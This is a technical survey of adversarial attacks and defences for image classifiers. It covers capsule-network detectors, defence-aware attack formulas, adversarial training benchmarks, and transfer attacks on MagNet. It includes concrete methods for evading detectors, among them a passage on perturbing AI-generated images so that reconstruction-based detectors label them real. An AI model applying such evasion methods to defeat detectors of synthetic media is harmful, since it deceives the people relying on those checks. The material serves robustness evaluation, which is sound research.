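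They also attacked adversarially trained capsule networks. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under PGD with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. ResNet-18 is an ordinary convolutional network.

| Dataset | Training | ResNet-18 | Capsule network, outputs attacked | Capsule network, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0 | 17.30 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 43.91 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
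| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with vote attacks added | – | 49.62 | 44.12 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 36.05 | 33.40 | 30.44 |
| SVHN | Adversarial, with vote attacks added | – | 39.13 | 34.92 |

After adversarial training, the capsule network has no clear advantage over ResNet-18. Adding vote attacks to the training on CIFAR-10 seems to help by four points against attacks on the outputs alone, but by only half a point against attacks on the votes. Training on vote attacks alone was ineffective because the network could adapt its routing to counteract them.

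Gu and colleagues then combined the vote attack with the two-stage reconstructive attack and aimed it at the 2019 detector. These are their untargeted PGD results on Fashion-MNIST, again as success rate/undetected rate at an FPR of 5%:

| Model and part attacked | Defence-unaware | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+R | 100/75.7 | 100/92.1 |
| CNN+CR | 97.9/67.9 | 96.2/81.2 |
| Capsule network, outputs | 90.6/51.4 | 89.7/78.2 |
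| Capsule network, votes | 94.7/55.3 | 95.6/86.1 |

The capsule network has the lowest undetected rate of the three models when the attacker targets the outputs, but its rate rises to 86.1%, higher than CNN+CR's, when the attacker targets the votes. The same change raises its rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN.

These figures are best compared only with each other. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues found that even ordinary PGD got past the capsule detector on 33.1% of images, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it never did. Gu and colleagues' description of the experiment doesn't give the perturbation budget for MNIST. A smaller budget than Qin and colleagues used might explain the difference, since it would leave less noise for the detector to pick up.

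Gu and colleagues also looked at the undetected SVHN pictures. With a budget of about 12/255, some had turned into the target digit, but others, particularly those with large digits or thin strokes, had not. The researchers saw no obvious difference between pictures from the two attacks, so the vote attack's extra successes don't seem to come from making the target digit clearer.

There appears to be no independent test of the 2020 deflection model. The vote attack may not transfer to it easily, because the model's paper lists only one round of routing in its appendix. If that round starts with equal weights, as is usual, the output capsules depend on something close to the plain average of the votes, and the attack has little routing to bypass. Routing then couldn't explain why ordinary PGD succeeded on only 49.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the reason would remain unknown.

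### The record since 2017

Detectors have a poor record when people other than their designers attack them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including one by Metzen and colleagues, and got past all ten. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, five made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

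One of the ten was a separate network that Gong and colleagues had trained to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of CW attacks that ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner treated the detector's alarm as an extra class alongside the N ordinary ones, with the score:

G_{N+1}(x) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F gives the classifier's raw scores, and Z_D gives the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the picture. As long as the highest class score is positive, the extra class has the highest combined score exactly when the detector flags the picture. An ordinary CW attack on the combined scores therefore has to fool both networks at once. It succeeded on every picture, and the average ℓ2 change was only about 10% larger than without the detector.

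They chose this formula because its two parts stay on a similar scale. They warn that the most obvious formula often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

Four years later, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke four newer, previously unbroken detectors. One plants patterns in the classifier to lure attackers, one reads hidden activations, one compares the classifier's output with that of a second copy that sees a transformed picture, and one examines statistics of neighbouring pixels. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded and went undetected at a false positive rate of 5%.

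| Detector | Designers' own attack | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 13 or less | 83 | 100 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | 9 or less | 93.1 | 100 |
| Steganalysis (SPAM) | 3 | 98.8 | 100 |

At the larger budget, all four defended classifiers had 0% accuracy and all four detectors caught 0% of the attacks. Even when the detectors could reject half of all clean pictures, the attacks succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues had the designers' own models for three of the detectors. They rebuilt the steganalysis detector, replacing its original final stage with a simpler network.

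None of the four reconstructs its input, so these results don't directly show that a capsule detector would fail too. They are relevant because of how the attack differs from the ones the designers had used.

### Why adding the two goals together can fail

The usual defence-aware attack minimises the sum L + λg, where L measures how far the classifier is from predicting the wrong label and g is the detector's score. The attack succeeds only if it both fools the classifier and evades the detector, but the sum can be low when it has done only one of these.

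Suppose that an attack succeeds only if both L and g are below zero, and that λ = 1. One altered picture has L = 0.5 and g = −10. It passes the detector, but the classifier still labels it correctly, so the attack fails. Another has L = −1 and g = −1, so it succeeds. The sums L + λg are −9.5 and −2, so an attack that minimises the sum would choose the first picture over the second.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attacker has used the budget to evade a detector that the picture already evaded. In this example, reducing λ to 0.05 gives sums of 0 and −1.05 and fixes the problem. But the right λ can differ from one picture to the next, and even during an attack on one picture. A tester who uses one value throughout will record some attacks that fail because of λ rather than the detector.

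One of the two proposed remedies, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time and never on a goal it has already met. If the picture doesn't yet have the target label, the next step reduces L, and if it does, the next step reduces g.

The two goals can still pull in opposite directions, so that each step undoes the last. Orthogonal projected gradient descent, which Yun and colleagues later used against RLT, removes the conflicting part. When reducing L, it uses the direction:

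∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

To change L, the attack uses the gradient of L without the part that lies along the gradient of g. A small enough step in this direction leaves g almost the same. To reduce g, the attack uses the gradient of g without the part that lies along the gradient of L.

The two-stage attack on the capsule detectors avoids some of these problems because it uses only the sign of each gradient, so their relative size doesn't matter. But β stays fixed, so the attack keeps lowering the reconstruction distance after the image is below the detection threshold, and its two updates can cancel out. The undetected rates from 2019 and 2020 are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve.

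Neither the selective nor the orthogonal attack is always stronger. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of pictures and the orthogonal attack on 37.4%. Against RLT, a plain sum with λ = 1 went undetected more often than the orthogonal attack. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against using their method without adapting it to the defence.

### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

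Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (August 2026) found the same weakness in a different kind of reconstruction detector, which tries to tell whether a picture came from an image generator. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, they attacked three such detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD.

Many image generators produce a compressed description of a picture and then use an autoencoder to turn it into pixels. That autoencoder usually reconstructs the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs. Detectors for these images therefore label a picture as generated when its reconstruction error is low, which is the opposite of the rule used by capsule detectors and MagNet.

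The attacker's task is also reversed: to make a generated picture pass as real, the attacker has to raise its reconstruction error. One of the two attacks changes the picture so that the autoencoder's compressed description of it moves as far as possible from the original description. The other directly increases the difference between the picture and its reconstruction, as measured by LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network's features to approximate how different two pictures look to people.

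Both attacks, using 20 steps of PGD, generally reduced the detectors' AUC to 0.5 or below at ℓ∞ budgets of only 3/255 or 4/255. The test used 100 real images and 300 generated images from three generators.

This attacker has an easier job than one facing a capsule detector. There is no separate classifier to fool, so the attacker has only one goal. The autoencoder is often public, which gives the attacker white-box access. Raising a reconstruction error is probably also easier than lowering it, because many small changes will make a picture harder to reconstruct. The result therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on a class-conditional detector will succeed, but it shows that a barely visible change to a picture can change its reconstruction error a lot.

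The full version of RDD includes a second score that may offer a partial defence. It measures how well the generator, and not only its autoencoder, can reconstruct the compressed description. As the attack grew stronger, this score got better at separating attacked pictures from real ones, because the attack had pushed those pictures away from what the generator normally produces. Demchenko and colleagues found that the score clearly weakened the attack on the compressed description but helped much less against the LPIPS attack. They tested it on only 100 pictures, and neither attack was designed to evade it.

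### Judging a defence-aware test

A reader can check most of the following from a paper's description of its attack:

1. **Every test appears in the attack's formula.** If the attack leaves one out, as CC-PGD does in practice with the local best test, the paper should explain why and show what happened when the testers included it.
2. **The attacker stays within the budget the defence claims to withstand.** *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) follows this rule when re-examining published defences, because breaking a defence with larger changes than it promised to handle doesn't refute its claim.
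3. **The attack runs until more steps stop helping.** The same paper used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. A fixed 20 or 50 steps can be enough to break a detector, but is weak evidence that one has survived.
4. **The testers tried several ways of combining the goals.** One sum with one value of λ isn't enough. Selective and orthogonal steps take only a few lines of code to add.
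5. **The attack succeeds every time when the budget is unlimited.** If it doesn't, the search is failing.
6. **The testers tried going around any part that might block gradients.** Routing is one example, and rounding or random choices are others.
7. **The results include untargeted attacks, with the success rate, undetected rate and FPR together.**
8. **Any claim that attacks changed the true label rests on a count.** People who don't know the purpose of the study should label white-box attacks at the stated budget, on each dataset for which the paper makes the claim.
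9. **Someone other than the designers has attacked the defence.** The designers of the four detectors broken in 2021 had all reported attack success rates of 13% or less.

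## Adversarial training: procedure, results and costs

Adversarial training needs no second network to catch altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the cross-entropy loss, and E is the average over training pictures x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a change δ within the budget. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the builder chooses to keep this worst-case loss small.

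### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so builders approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. In its basic form, a training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled pictures.
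2. Run PGD on each picture from a random start, with ten steps of 2/255.
3. Treat the altered pictures as fixed, compute the network's loss on them with the original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

Ten steps of 2 brightness levels can move a pixel value by 20 levels in total. The allowed range is 16 levels wide, so each value can reach either limit from any starting point within it. The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one, and stored attacks would soon be out of date.

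Adversarial training with one attack step instead of ten avoids most of the computation, but it can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 with N-FGSM, which adds random noise and then takes a single step. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.78% with PGD training and 22.68% with N-FGSM. At 32/255, it was 4.13% with PGD training and 0% with N-FGSM. The usual explanation is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack by distorting its own gradients and loses its resistance to other attacks.

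### Weighing clean against robust accuracy

The basic objective trains only on altered pictures, so the builder has no direct control over how much accuracy the network loses on clean ones. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean picture. The second is the largest difference an attacker can cause between the predicted probabilities for the clean and altered pictures. Raising β makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5.

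On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, the TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%. The 2017 network, which has the same architecture, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The new loss may not account for the whole nine-point gain in robust accuracy, because the TRADES network's budget was slightly smaller (0.031 instead of 8/255) and its training may have differed in other ways.

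### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Much of the later progress came from using more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those pictures without resisting attacks on new ones. Two RobustBench entries from a 2020 paper illustrate the effect of adding data. Both are for a WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network (the numbers give its depth and width). Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the network had a robust accuracy of 57.14% and a clean accuracy of 85.29%. With extra real pictures, these rose to 65.87% and 91.10%.

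Suitable real images are limited, so researchers turned to image generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself. This works even though the generator is trained only on images that were already available for training the classifier. The generator turns those 50,000 images into millions of plausible variations, which provide new images to attack during adversarial training.

The table reports white-box results, in per cent, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy is the lowest that RobustBench lists for each network.

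| Year | Network | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled real pictures | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real pictures | 91.10 | 65.87 |
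| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The quality of the synthetic pictures matters as well as their number. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 63.38% with 100 million synthetic pictures in 2021, and 67.31% with 20 million from a better generator in 2023. Researchers measure this quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators.

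The last row shows the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained it on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million synthetic pictures, and mixed in one real picture for every seven synthetic ones. Real pictures were useful but not essential, since another of their networks, trained only on synthetic pictures, still reached 71.7%.

With accuracy under attack at 73.71%, an attacker with full access can still get a wrong label on 26.29% of the test pictures. The network mislabels 6.32% without an attack, so the attack makes the network mislabel about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

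That record has stood for two years and was still the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's April 2026 standings. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July that the newest network anywhere in the standings it used dated from 2024. Progress may have stopped, or fewer people may simply be submitting their networks.

For ImageNet, where the standard ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, the top model in Bunzel's survey has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. RobustBench's list may understate what is possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a large vision transformer, adversarially trained on about a billion web images, beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, which probably puts it well above 62.12%.

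### How a robust accuracy comes out too high

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robust accuracies were often more than ten percentage points too high.

Some of those figures came from attacks with too few steps or badly chosen step sizes. Others came from hidden gradients, which are close to zero or point in useless directions, so PGD stops making progress even though an adversarial example lies nearby. This can happen without any special component. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

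AutoAttack guards against this by attacking in four different ways, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with step sizes that adjust themselves.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses a loss based on the ratio of differences between class scores, which doesn't vanish when the network is very confident.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class.
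- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients.

This can leave a defence with almost no accuracy on attacked pictures, as two networks at the lower end of RobustBench show. One, from the computer-vision conference ICCV 2019, labels 89.16% of clean pictures correctly and 0.28% of attacked ones. The other, from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2020, labels 93.79% of clean pictures correctly and 0.26% of attacked ones.

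Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, particularly when someone adds a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, from 2024, flattens small variations in the hidden features after training. A 2021 defence adds a block built from a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), which processes the features through a continuous equation instead of a fixed series of layers. Both seemed to make the underlying network more robust under AutoAttack. The table compares these scores, in per cent, with the lowest that RobustBench now lists.

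| Added component | Underlying network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In all four cases, a stronger attack turned an apparent gain into a loss. Against MeanSparse, the testers ran APGD and replaced the component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Against the neural ODE, they computed the attack on the underlying network and transferred it. Neither method is complicated, but both required someone to work out how the defence might be interfering with the attack.

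Further attacks have lowered the accuracy of the networks without added components much less. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT reduced the leading adversarially trained network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. For several older CIFAR-10 networks, further attacks lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. The 73.71% figure is unchanged, but this shows only that nobody has reported a lower one.

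The leaderboard column for the best known attack is therefore the better one to use. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, so MeanSparse, at 75.28%, is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in his survey. The ImageNet leader, at 62.12%, is also a MeanSparse network, and if its score is inflated by a similar amount, the true figure is nearer 60%.

Several symptoms give hidden gradients away:

- A simple attack and AutoAttack disagree. For networks trained in the usual way, 40 steps of PGD on a suitable loss give an accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack does. A gap of ten points suggests that PGD was getting stuck.
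- An attack without gradients finds mistakes that gradient attacks miss. One network with an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, with one more run of APGD-CE, brought it down to 7.40%.
- A transferred attack does better than a direct one, as with the neural ODE. The direct attacker knows more and ought to win.

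RobustBench marks some AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable. It marks the last two of these networks but not the MeanSparse ones, so the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that a result is reliable. RobustBench accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these requirements often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust.

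*Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can also hide gradients under some settings. A builder who changes the training procedure therefore has to test the model again.

A few networks also have a proven lower bound on their accuracy under attack. One on RobustBench provably labels 32.24% of test pictures correctly under every change within the budget. AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.40 percentage points. The guarantee comes with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%.

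### A ceiling near 90%

Since larger networks and more synthetic pictures had raised robust accuracy for years, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could continue. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million pictures from generators of different quality, and fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic pictures, one of the formulas is:

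loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, a, b and E are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. Lower-quality pictures raise both B and E.

The fits implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of computing power used to train it. With the same amount of computing power, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about a point more than the 2023 record. When the synthetic pictures are good, the fits imply that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. They also predict that halving the network from its ideal size requires only about 10% more training, which is worthwhile if the classifier will be run many times.

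When loss is converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that accuracy will level off at only about 90%, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Getting close to this level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this is hundreds of millions of times more.

This forecast extrapolates far beyond the data, and its ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas. Two include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, estimated at 0.55 or 0.56 for pictures from one generator. The third has no floor and predicts a loss of 0.50 for the same pictures at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is lower than either estimate.

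The human study provides separate evidence for a ceiling. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the forecast.

Some of the attacked pictures had become hard to recognise, and others looked like something else. With GPT-4 as a fourth labeller, the researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid, and in 39% of those, a majority of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. So even within a budget of 8/255, an attack on a robust network sometimes makes a deer look like a horse to people. The capsule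 papers offered the same defence of their undetected attacks, but here that defence applies to only about 11% of the network's errors.

The human figure is rough. Only three people labelled the pictures, all of them authors or colleagues. They scored about 25 points higher on the original pictures but would still have got roughly 300 wrong with no attack, so about a third of their errors came from pictures that were already hard. The attack also targeted one particular network. AutoAttack would have changed the pictures differently for another network, so 90% is not a fixed property of the benchmark.

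Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures therefore don't explain why the best network does so much worse than people, though they are part of the reason nobody should expect 100% on this benchmark.

### More data without the attacks

Hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures helped because the training procedure attacked them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on whether training on enough pictures could make an ordinary classifier robust without the attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, they tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They changed the test pictures visibly, with colour shifts, semi-transparent geometric masks, blur and changes of artistic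 style, and measured the share of correctly labelled pictures that the models mislabelled after each change.

Ten times more training data was associated with a success rate about 3.2 points lower. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times more data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 12.5. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the success rate by about 13 points under the first estimate and by two points under the second.

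Careful selection of training images seemed to matter more than volume. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million curated images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

The study doesn't show how more data would affect robustness to PGD or AutoAttack, because none of its attacks used gradients or kept to a small perturbation budget. The ordinarily trained network in the first table, which has a robust accuracy of zero, is better evidence on that question. But if billions of extra images give so little protection against changes that weren't optimised against the model, there is little reason to expect them to stop an attacker who uses its gradients.

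### What it costs

Each step of TRADES adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one pass is the work of running a batch through the network once. An ordinary step takes about three passes: one to compute the output and two to compute the gradients for the weights. A TRADES step takes 27. The attack uses 21 of these, two for each of its ten steps and one for the clean pictures. The loss and the weight update use the other six, because they involve both the clean and the altered version of each picture.

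Larger networks and datasets multiply the computation further. At the processor speed assumed in the 3,000-year estimate, 10²¹ operations would take one high-end processor about 27 days, and real training runs rarely reach that speed. Training the record network to classify 32×32-pixel images into ten classes took more than 10²¹ operations.

Builders with smaller budgets can still get moderate robustness. The WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.31% robust accuracy when trained with 20 million synthetic images. A much smaller ResNet-18 reaches 55.54% with 10 million, which is higher than the far larger TRADES network reached in 2019. Once trained, a robust network takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

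How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the network used for comparison. On RobustBench, the 2024 record network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, an old and fairly small network. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind in Bunzel's survey has an accuracy of 99.50%, and the robust network makes about 12 or 13 times as many errors on clean pictures.

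Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench's standings for four combinations of dataset and budget with ordinary classifiers. The fairest of his comparisons uses only those for which he found a published result for the same architecture with ordinary training:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 |
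| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 |

These averages include many older networks, and the published results come from different training recipes, so someone training a network now will probably lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it has more classes and therefore more pairs that look alike, and a small change can easily push an image across the border between two similar classes.

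Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. MixedNUTS, from 2024, does this and reaches 95.19% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.71% under attack. A robust WideResNet-70-16 alone, the same kind of network that MixedNUTS uses, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination gains about two points on clean pictures and loses about one under attack, and it has to run two large networks for each picture.

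### Outside the training budget

Adversarial training trains the network only against the changes allowed in the inner maximum. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, training changes each colour value in a picture by at most 8 levels. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the other standard one for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change a single value by 127 levels. RobustBench therefore ranks networks separately for each norm and budget, and a high rank in one list is weak evidence of a high rank in another.

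Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing would give 10%. If the researchers retrained the network for each budget, as is common in such comparisons, one trained only at 8/255 would probably do even worse at the larger budgets.

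Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that the attacks used in training also produce invalid pictures. If an attack changes a picture of a deer so that it shows a horse, training still teaches the network to call it a deer. A larger budget presumably makes such errors more common, so the training budget should match the changes that an attacker could plausibly make, with little added for safety.

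The protection is also narrow when the changes are visible. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50, placing geometric masks on half of the training pictures. The resulting protection extended to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours.

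## Transfer attacks against both defences

Most companies keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker often has to compute the attack on a substitute model and transfer it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this the most realistic kind of attack. A transfer attack may need only one submission, so limiting how many queries each user sends may not stop it.

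A transfer test has four steps:

1. The tester trains or downloads one or more substitutes for the target's task.
2. The tester runs a white-box attack on the substitutes, within the perturbation budget.
3. The tester submits each altered picture to the target, without using the response to improve the attack.
4. The tester counts the wrong labels, or only the undetected ones if the target has a detector.

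The second step usually succeeds on nearly every picture. Success at the fourth depends on how much the substitute has in common with the target, and a longer attack doesn't make up for a poor substitute. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran nine transfer attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Using five times as many iterations raised the success rate by at most about three percentage points.

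### Choosing a substitute

Architecture has some effect on how well attacks transfer. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) computed attacks on many ordinarily trained networks and tried each attack on the others. ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, were the best substitutes, and vision transformers were the hardest targets. Attacks also tended to work less well on a different type of architecture, so a tester who attacks a transformer using only one convolutional substitute may overestimate the transformer's robustness.

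Public training data makes a transfer attack easier to prepare. Anyone can download CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and train a network on the same pictures the target was trained on. Someone attacking a system trained on private medical scans would first have to collect and label their own scans.

The attacker must also decide whether the substitute model should copy the target's defence. The substitute can include a detector or be adversarially trained, whichever the target uses. This choice affects the results for both defences more than the architecture does, but testers often leave it out.

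Finally, the tester has to decide whether to report the average result over many substitutes or the worst case. The average represents an attacker who picks a substitute at random, and the worst case represents one who picks well. These results can differ widely for the same target.

### Capsule and convolutional detectors

The retrained copy that Qin and colleagues used in 2019 is a very good substitute, because it includes the reconstruction network as well as the classifier. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Each entry is the success rate/undetected rate in per cent, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

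| Target | PGD from a retrained copy | R-PGD from a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 8.5/0.0 | 10.4/2.4 |
| CNN+CR | 32.6/0.0 | 42.7/24.9 |
| CNN+R | 27.6/0.0 | 25.2/8.9 |

Ordinary PGD never evaded a detector, with or without white-box access. R-PGD sometimes did, but far less often than with white-box access, where its undetected rates were 37.9%, 87.7% and 70.5% in the same order.

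Class conditioning made the convolutional detector worse in this test. About 58% of the attacks that fooled CNN+CR also passed its detector, compared with 35% for CNN+R and 23% for the capsule network.

R-PGD also produced more wrong labels than PGD on two of the three models, even though part of its optimisation targets the detector. With white-box access, PGD produced more. R-PGD may transfer better because an image that can be reconstructed as the wrong class looks slightly more like that class, and a second network is more likely to respond to that resemblance than to noise fitted to the first network's weights. R-PGD had no such advantage on CNN+R, the only model without class conditioning.

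The low success rates against the capsule network are harder to interpret, because each model was tested only on attacks computed on a copy of itself. An attacker can use any substitute, and a capsule network may be a poor one. If routing obscures useful gradients, as Gu and colleagues suspected, a vote attack computed on the copy might transfer better. Frosst and colleagues also wrote in 2018 that earlier work had found capsule networks as vulnerable to black-box attacks as convolutional ones, which doesn't fit well with success rates of 8.5% and 32.6%.

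They did try a convolutional substitute, but in a test that was much easier for the detectors. They trained a plain network with two convolutional layers and no reconstruction network, attacked it with single-step FGSM at a range of budgets, and passed the resulting images to all three kinds of detector. The detectors caught the successful attacks accurately. However, this attacker didn't know about the detector and used only one step, so the result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform against a capable attacker.

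Qin and colleagues report their CIFAR-10 transfer results only as a curve. At a budget of 8/255, R-PGD attacks transferred from a retrained copy of the capsule network went undetected much less often than white-box R-PGD attacks across the range of FPRs. They conclude that capsule networks greatly reduce the threat from transfer attacks. However, the graph shows transfer results only for the capsule network, and attacks on most networks weaken when transferred, so it doesn't show that capsules caused the drop.

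### How MagNet fell

MagNet's designers claimed that its autoencoders would protect a classifier as long as their weights stayed secret. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* by building their own copy of the defence.

Their attacker had the classifier's weights and knew that MagNet was protecting it, but didn't have the defender's 16 autoencoders. The attacker trained 32 others and looked for the smallest change that would beat all of them together:

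minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The term ℓ_c adds up, over the attacker's own reformers, how far the chosen wrong label is from being the top prediction. The term ℓ_d adds up how far each detector's score is above its threshold. A detector that the picture already passes adds nothing to ℓ_d, so lowering that detector's score further does not reduce ℓ_d. A search sets the constants c and d.

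They also allowed for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's by making their own detectors stricter. Their detectors flagged 1% of clean pictures, while the defender's flagged 0.1%, so a picture that passed theirs was likely to pass the defender's too.

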